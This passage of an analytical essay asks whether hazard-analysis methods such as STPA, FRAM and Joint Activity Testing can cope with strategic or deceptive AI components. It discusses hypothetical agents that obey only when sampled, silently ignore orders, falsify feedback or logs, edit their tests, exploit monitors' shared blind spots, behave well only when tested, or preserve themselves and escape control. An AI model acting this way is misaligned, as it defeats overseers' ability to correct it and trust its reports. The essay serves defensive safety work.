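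The researchers did drop a different FRAM assumption, that machines vary little. Their agent's behavior varies as much as a person's, but at machine speed. To account for this, they only had to describe a wider range of results. A strategic agent is harder to fit into FRAM because its results do not vary around a goal it shares with everyone else. To predict them, an analyst needs to know the agent's goal and what it knows about the safeguards.

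### Asking what before asking why

STPA is less exposed to this problem because of the order of its steps. Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to define hazards regardless of their cause, and Leveson writes that the method does not distinguish intentional causes from unintentional ones. Merging code that nobody has independently verified is a hazard whether or not the agent is honest. This hazard leads to rules such as holding code back until somebody has checked it. Externally enforced policies of this kind would have preserved the pilots' altitude limits.

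The fourth step can still account for intent. Carlucci and colleagues sorted their explanations for unsafe orders into 35 general types. Most involve delay, confusion or misplaced trust, but one is false or fabricated feedback, another is a component that works around a restriction, and a third is a shutdown that needs the component's cooperation.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, go further in this direction, although they say their framework does not try to address alignment. They seem to mean that they take an AI's goals as given and ask only how people might lose control of it. Their list of causes includes an AI that has its own goals, an AI that behaves well only when it is being tested, and an AI that manipulates the information its overseers receive. They leave out malicious people and collusion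 between AI agents in different systems.

In their worked example, an intelligence agency has an AI agent read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots, while officers check a sample of its decisions. In one scenario, the agent predicts which conversations the officers will sample and follows its instructions only in those. In another, the officers order it to flag every message containing a certain term. The agent ignores the order without telling them, because the false alarms would overwhelm the staff who handle them. When the officers notice and make the agent comply, they increase the risk that staff will miss a real bomb.

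At the third step, both scenarios look like an agent that does not carry out an order, but the remedies are nearly opposite. In the first, the officers need samples that the agent cannot predict and probably a different agent. In the second, they should withdraw the order and ask why the agent ignored it, though they might reasonably want a different agent there too, since this one disobeyed without telling them. An analyst can find the hazard without considering the agent's intent, but has to consider it to choose the right remedy.

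### When failures are chosen

Indifference to intent also makes it harder for a company to decide which hazards to address first. Carlucci and colleagues do not rank the hazards, and leave this to companies with records of past incidents. Leveson's definition of risk helps somewhat. She measures risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety rules, whereas traditional methods use the probability of failure, which means little for a component that chooses when to fail.

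A company with a limited budget will look at how often each kind of failure has occurred, but those frequencies can mislead it if the agent is deceptive. Suppose its records contain 100 faulty changes that reached live systems, 60 through hurried review, 30 through gaps in the tests and 10 through unmonitored tools. Fixing the review process would prevent up to 60% of similar faults from an honest agent, which would not seek another route. But an agent trying to get a particular change through could use gaps in the tests or unmonitored tools instead, so the same spending might give almost no protection until the company closed all three routes. The records probably also omit deceptions that succeeded.

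A similar doubt applies to a hazard that Carlucci and colleagues considered but dropped, in which an agent accidentally leaks confidential data during ordinary work. They judged it unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed. That judgment is reasonable for accidents, but an agent trying to leak the data would need a separate assessment.

Layers of safeguards are also less independent when an agent chooses its failures. Two safeguards may share blind spots, as copies of a model do. If the agent is honest, a company can measure this overlap by counting the past mistakes that both missed. That count is little help in predicting how often both will miss the actions of an agent that knows their shared blind spots, because the agent will concentrate its efforts there.

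One of the eight hazards on the researchers' list is that the system under evaluation influences the criteria for evaluating it. Their own analysis has a mild version of this problem. They had a language model draft about 250 explanations for unsafe orders and a second copy sort them into types. They checked the results, but a person checking a list can spot a bad entry more easily than a missing one, and they warn that the model's help may have skewed which possibilities they considered. Nothing suggests that it did any harm.

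Feedback is the hardest part to repair. For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask whether an adversary could forge, block or alter the feedback. In their examples, an outside attacker interferes with the wheel-speed signal in an aircraft's braking system. They define a system as a set of components that act together towards "some common goal", which leaves no obvious place for a component that pursues a different goal and writes part of the feedback itself.

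*Engineering a safer world* (2026), an essay named after Leveson's book and written by a former risk modeller at the UK AI Security Institute, argues that AI is special because an AI agent, unlike a chemical reactor, can in principle act on any of the levels that are supposed to control it. It could alter logs, mislead its user or influence the managers and officials above the user. The essay concludes that controlling AI is potentially a security problem, with an adversary inside the control loop.

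Analysts could adapt the fourth step of STPA by doing it twice. The first time, they would ask how each component might cause the unsafe order by mistake. The second time, they would assume the AI agent has a specific aim, such as getting its changes accepted, list what it could find out about the safeguards, and ask what it would do. In this pass, they should treat all copies of a model as a single component, since the copies may share the aim. Doing the step twice would make the analysis longer, and the analysis would still miss any aim the analysts did not think of.

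Carlucci and colleagues want companies to report regularly on how well their safeguards work, with summaries for the public and full data for an auditor. They suggest measures such as the time between an alert and a response, the amount of AI-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. These would reveal drift, and an agent cannot easily distort them if the company's own systems do the counting. A drop in alerts would be ambiguous because it could come from a better agent or from one that has learned what sets off the monitors.

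A more direct measure is to instruct an agent to attempt sabotage and see whether the monitors detect it. According to the public documents, companies already do this. The test shows how strong the controls are against failures that somebody chooses, but if the agent holds back, the controls will look stronger than they are.

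## Whether cognitive systems engineering needs revision

Analysts can adapt a hazard analysis to a deceptive agent by repeating one of its steps. It is less clear whether small repairs like this are enough for cognitive systems engineering as a whole. Researchers have given, or their methods imply, four different answers:

- The existing methods suffice, because they study behaviour and what constrains it, whatever the cause.
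- The methods need an added account of strategic components, which pursue aims of their own and choose when to do so.
- Designers should stop treating AI as a teammate and build it as a tool.
- Alignment is a property of the person and the AI together, so nobody can secure it by working on the AI alone.

None of the researchers below says outright that the existing methods suffice. That position is an inference from how the methods work, as is part of the case for strategic components. The tool view and the whole-system view each have open defenders.

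### Nurses with a misleading adviser

The best support for the existing methods comes from Joint Activity Testing, which measures how people perform alongside an AI when it does well, moderately and badly. Woods, who co-founded cognitive systems engineering, helped develop it. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes a test with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient from 1 to 10. They worked without AI, with a predicted chance that the patient would need emergency attention, with notes marking the relevant vital signs, or with both the prediction and the notes.

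Compared with working without AI, the nurses did 53% to 67% better when the predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. Notes alone had a similar but weaker effect, and adding them to the predictions changed little. The program struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and its misleading predictions led them to get those cases wrong too. Morey and colleagues do not think the nurses were lazy or had consciously left the decision to the program. Follow-up analyses suggest that the nurses could not reliably tell when the program was wrong.

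An average over all cases would have hidden this harm. As a rough illustration, if a program improves nurses' performance by 60% when it is right, worsens it by 108% when it misleads them, and misleads them in 5% of cases, the average gain is still about 52% (0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 108). This assumes that nurses without AI do equally well on both kinds of case. The average gain would disappear only if the program misled them in about 36% of cases. Morey and colleagues therefore want testers to report an AI's good and bad performance separately.

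The test does not require knowing why a prediction is wrong. A false "low risk" prediction does the same harm whether it comes from a faulty sensor, poor training data or a program that tends to keep beds free. If a hospital finds that its nurses cannot recover from such a prediction, it should change the arrangement whatever the cause.

But Joint Activity Testing would probably not expose a component that behaves well until the stakes are high. A selective program would make accurate predictions on all ten cases, and the hospital would see only the large benefit. Testers can instead script false predictions themselves, as the drone researchers did with their coloured frames. They would learn how much harm a false prediction does and which patients are most at risk from one, so the hospital would know where to require a second opinion. But they would still not know whether this program is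 likely to make false predictions on purpose.

The methods of cognitive systems engineering may not suffice if a component behaves better when someone is watching, because engineers watch people and machines at work to infer how they will work later. People can also behave better when watched, and field researchers deal with this by staying until people get used to them. This may not work with a model, which can start every session afresh and recognise the same signs of a test each time.

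Morey and colleagues accept that no test before deployment can cover everything, and want evaluations to focus on helping professionals notice and recover from failures during real work. This is good advice whatever the cause of a failure. However, professionals need some sign that something is wrong before they can recover, and a deceptive component would try to hide it. The existing methods are therefore better at limiting the damage from a bad component than at establishing how far to rely on a component that is apparently good.

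### Imagined machines with aims of their own

Some human factors researchers have concluded that AI brings new kinds of risk. Peter Hancock's 2022 paper *Avoiding Adverse Autonomous Agent Actions* is an argument about the future, not an experiment. According to Kieslich's (2021) *Societal Reactions to Hopes and Threats of Autonomous Agent Actions*, Hancock expects machines to become truly independent agents in the near future, sees both great promise and existential danger in this, and proposes ways to prepare. Hancock has since predicted that advanced systems will try to manipulate the constraints people place on them.

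The journal published commentaries on Hancock's paper. Kieslich agrees that the growth of AI is unstoppable but writes about public opinion, which may exaggerate both the benefits and the threats. Carroll (2022) titled another commentary *Should humans look forward to autonomous others?* Hancock's paper gives analysts a reason to look for a component that turns against its users, but this kind of argument cannot identify one.

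In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) applied two of the field's own methods to a hypothetical uncrewed combat aircraft run by artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with a range of abilities like a person's. In the "broken nodes" method, analysts map a system's purposes, functions and equipment, and ask what would happen if each one failed. In the "broken links" method, they map who passes information to whom, and ask what would happen if that information did not arrive. An earlier version, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (2022), used only broken nodes.

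They sorted the risks they found into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. They concluded that existing defence procedures can manage most of the performance risks, but that conventional safety management has never had to deal with goal alignment or super-intelligence. They call for new controls on the developers, inside the AGI and in the wider system. This is the clearest statement from within human factors research that its usual safeguards are incomplete. It does not offer a theory of components that choose when to misbehave, so readers have to infer one.

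*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (2023), a related study, shows how the broken-links method would treat deception. It describes MILTON, a hypothetical AGI that manages the roads of an Australian state around 2050. The researchers identified 363 risks to the system's stated goals of safety, efficiency, sustainability and economic performance. They also identified risks beyond those goals, including that MILTON might preserve itself or escape human control.

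This method counts a link as broken when information fails to get through. If MILTON withholds crash data from the government, the analysts will find the hazard, whatever MILTON's reason. But if MILTON reports a crash rate that is 20% too low, information still gets through, so the method counts the link as intact. A deceptive component would usually send false data rather than withhold data, because people are more likely to question a missing number than a plausible one.

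To keep the analysis focused on MILTON, the study also drew only the links between MILTON and other parties, and left out links among those parties, such as between drivers and the government. This is reasonable if MILTON is honest, but if it may not be, the missing links matter most, because drivers' complaints and hospital records could reveal crashes that MILTON left out of its figures.

Analysts using the method can therefore find a deceptive component only if they already have the possibility of deception in mind. They may have had it in mind here, since the paper's introduction lists escape from human control among the risks earlier writers had proposed. Neither study could expose a real component that behaves well until the stakes are high, because both examined imagined systems.

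An account of strategic components would make this idea a standard part of the method. But the analysis could easily become unmanageable, because analysts can imagine endless hidden aims for a machine, and each would require its own scenarios. Security engineers already have methods for dealing with adversaries, so one could argue that cognitive systems engineers should leave the problem to them.

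Analysts can keep the list of possible aims short by including only those that the component's training could plausibly have rewarded, such as getting work approved. Security engineers do not usually measure how a false "low risk" changes a nurse's judgment, or how a shared display misleads eight people at once. A deceptive AI does much of its damage through such effects on people, which cognitive systems engineers know how to study. Scott McLean, who worked on the aircraft study, has argued that the field's methods are too static and slow for advanced AI and should draw on computer simulations. A simulation could include an agent that waits for the safeguards to weaken, which is hard to show in a fixed diagram.

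### Tools instead of teammates

Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass argued in 2007 that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that people need in a teammate, and that human teams may reject them. In *Human Centered AI*, Shneiderman (2021) objects more broadly to designing for autonomy first, which he blames for stock market flash crashes, fatal accidents with self-driving cars and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He prefers metaphors such as "supertools" and "active appliances", which make clear that the machine serves people's goals and people stay in control.

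Shneiderman does not want less automation. In slides from the same year, he draws human control and computer automation as separate scales, so a design can have a lot of both. He also argues that only humans are legally and morally liable, and that computers are useful because they have abilities people lack, such as superhuman sensors. Bryson's *Limits of Autonomy* (2026) similarly calls current AI systems "by no means autonomous". Her diagram shows a model derived from human culture, with guardrails that people designed and trained.

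This argument does not depend on misalignment, but it is stronger when a component may be misaligned. People do not expect a tool to be loyal, so they are less likely to take its politeness as evidence of commitment. A tool that acts only when someone uses it also has fewer chances to pursue an aim of its own. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues on related grounds that systems that leave people some control offer a better balance of risk and benefit.

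The National Academies committee disagreed. It argued that people and AI can depend on each other in ways that a soldier and a helmet cannot, and that the need for coordination grows as machines become more capable. Armies already work with dogs and other animals, so a teammate need not be human. Calling an AI a teammate also does not give it equal authority. The committee cited an article by Klein, Feltovich and Woods as making points similar to Shneiderman's, although all three had helped write the Basic Compact. *Should we Make AI More Tool-like or Teammate-Like?* (2025), a set of essays in a cognitive engineering journal, addresses the same question.

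The nurses' results are hard to reconcile with the tool view. A percentage on a screen, with no name, personality or promise of help, is about as tool-like as AI can be, yet it made trained nurses do much worse. Calling a coding agent a tool also would not stop it from editing its tests.

Shneiderman could reply that designing AI as a tool limits its authority as well as changing what it is called. A system that only shows a nurse a percentage cannot discharge a patient, although the percentage can still mislead the nurse. The reply is therefore stronger for harmful actions than for harmful advice. Tool design also makes an agent that could work alone for hours much less useful to a company, because the company must start and approve every step.

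Advocates of the tool and team views are closer than their metaphors suggest, since both want people to be in charge. The tool view gives the better default for what a component that may be misaligned can do unsupervised. Advocates of the team view pay more attention to what the component should communicate, such as a warning that it cannot finish a job. A designer can limit an agent's permissions like a tool's and still want it to object to a dangerous instruction.

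### Misalignment in the pair

*AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) argues that treating AI as either a tool or a separate agent misses how it influences people. AI systems increasingly determine what people see, how options are presented and when people are prompted to decide, before anyone starts to deliberate. The paper concludes that misalignment then becomes "a property of the human–AI system as a whole", and that constraining the AI from outside cannot fix it. It proposes co-regulation, in which people and AI continually limit and adjust each other, through designs that require justifications, communicate uncertainty and draw on varied sources.

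For example, a manager who reads AI summaries of job applications for a year may come to care mainly about what the summaries mention. Even if every summary is accurate and the manager is conscientious, the firm might hire people it would not have wanted a year earlier. Testing the AI alone would reveal nothing wrong. Woods made the same kind of argument in 1985, so this position in some ways returns to the field's founding idea.

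It also suggests a useful way to measure reliance on AI. Gutoreva and colleagues cite research that distinguishes the error of delegating too many or too few decisions from that of delegating the wrong ones. A doctor might hand the right number of scans to an AI, say 80 of 100, but keep the 20 that the AI reads best. Measuring only how often the doctor delegates would miss this second error.

However, harm that appears in the pair may still be caused by one part. If a coding agent edits tests for every developer who uses it, retraining the developers will not help. Analysts can check for this by keeping the model and changing the people, then keeping the people and changing the model. If the misconduct continues when the people change and stops when the model changes, the remedy should target the model. If it appears only with certain people or working arrangements, Gutoreva and colleagues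 have the better diagnosis.

Thinking of AI as part of oneself could also make deception easier. Gutoreva and colleagues describe people's ability to judge a speaker's competence, incentives and possible deceit, but people use this ability on others and may not apply it to something they regard as part of their own mind. They reply that people are already absorbing AI into their thinking, and that better designs would prompt them to check sources when the stakes are high. Such prompts help if people can open the sources themselves, but a deceptive AI could still choose which sources to list and how much doubt to express.

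They suggest measuring how closely a person is coupled to an AI by how much information each one's decisions carry about the other's. A high value would show that their decisions tend to vary together, but not which of them leads or whether the person benefits. They acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that claims based mainly on conversational models may not apply to agents that work over long periods. The second gap is serious because they use such agents to argue that older forms of supervision no longer work.

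### What suspicion costs

An account of strategic components could encourage people to treat every AI as an adversary and lose most of the joint system's value. Nurses who ignored every prediction would avoid the misleading ones but forgo the 53% to 67% improvement from the best ones.

The loss in ordinary work can be just as large. A company might give an agent 100 tasks a day, each of which would take a person 30 minutes. If a reviewer who uses the agent's explanation needs 10 minutes per task, the agent saves about 33 hours a day. An independent check that ignores the explanation might take 25 minutes, and checking every task this way would reduce the saving to about 8 hours.

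If only ten of the tasks could do serious harm, the company can check those ten independently, review the rest as usual, and still save about 31 hours. For this to work, the company has to sort the tasks by what the agent could do with its access, not by how the agent describes them.

Suspicion also interferes with coordination. People who hide the purpose of a request from a possible adversary make honest misunderstandings more likely. If they dismiss every report of trouble as a trick, an honest agent has no way to tell them that a task is impossible.

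A sensible compromise is to trust some of an agent's reports more than others. An admission of failure usually deserves more belief than a claim of success, because success earns approval. But the fuel-saving copilot might falsely report that an altitude limit would not load, so people should check a reported inability when it suits an aim the agent might have.

### Additions to an ordinary analysis

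Of the four answers, adding an account of strategic components fits the evidence best. The existing methods identify many of the right hazards, and limits on authority help whether a component is clumsy or deceptive. But the methods lack a routine way to examine what goals a component might have and whose claims the analysis relies on. The table lists specific additions and, for each, a result that would show a given system doesn't need it.

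| Addition | What the analyst does | Result that would make it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|
| A second entry for goals | Records the outcome a component's behaviour favours, beside the goal people gave it | The component follows its assigned goal whenever testers make the two conflict |
| A source for every report | Marks feedback as the activity itself, a trace that something else records, or self-report | People make the same decisions without the self-reports |
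| False links | Asks what follows if information arrives but is false in a way that suits the sender | The question leads to no safeguard that the ordinary analysis had missed |
| Links that bypass the AI | Draws the channels through which other parties could contradict it | People catch planted false reports just as often without those channels |
| Chosen timing | Assumes that failures come when safeguards are weakest | Testers who know the weak moments do no more damage than faults planted at random |
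| One entry for all copies | Treats copies of a model as a single component | Copies fail together no more often than chance predicts |
| Matched tests | Varies only how much a situation looks like a test | The component behaves the same in versions it takes to be real and versions it takes to be tests |

Some of these results are easy to obtain. If two copies of a model each miss 2% of 5,000 planted faults, and their misses are independent, about two faults should be missed by both (0.02 × 0.02 × 5,000). If both miss the same 40, the analyst should treat them as one component. If they have only two or three misses in common, the analyst can safely list them separately, at least for faults like those in the test.

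The matched tests are harder to interpret, because a model may recognise every version as a test. Identical behaviour counts in its favour only if there is separate evidence that it took some versions to be real use, for example from tools that read its internal activity. The entry for goals has a similar weakness, because testers can only create conflicts they have thought of.

The additions also need to be tested together, because a longer analysis is not necessarily better. Two teams of analysts could spend equal time analyzing the same company, one using the ordinary method and the other the revised one. The company would then build each team's safeguards into an isolated copy of its systems. In each copy, one agent would do ordinary work honestly and another would have instructions to get harmful changes accepted. The researchers would measure how many harmful changes got through and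 how much honest work the safeguards delayed or blocked.

If the ordinary safeguards stopped as many harmful changes as the revised ones, those who think the existing methods suffice would be right about systems of that kind. If the revised safeguards stopped more but also blocked much of the honest agent's work, the company would have to decide whether the added protection justified the lost work. An agent that follows instructions to cheat may be more or less inventive than one that learned to cheat in training, so researchers would need to repeat the trial with models trained to misbehave, as Redwood's were.
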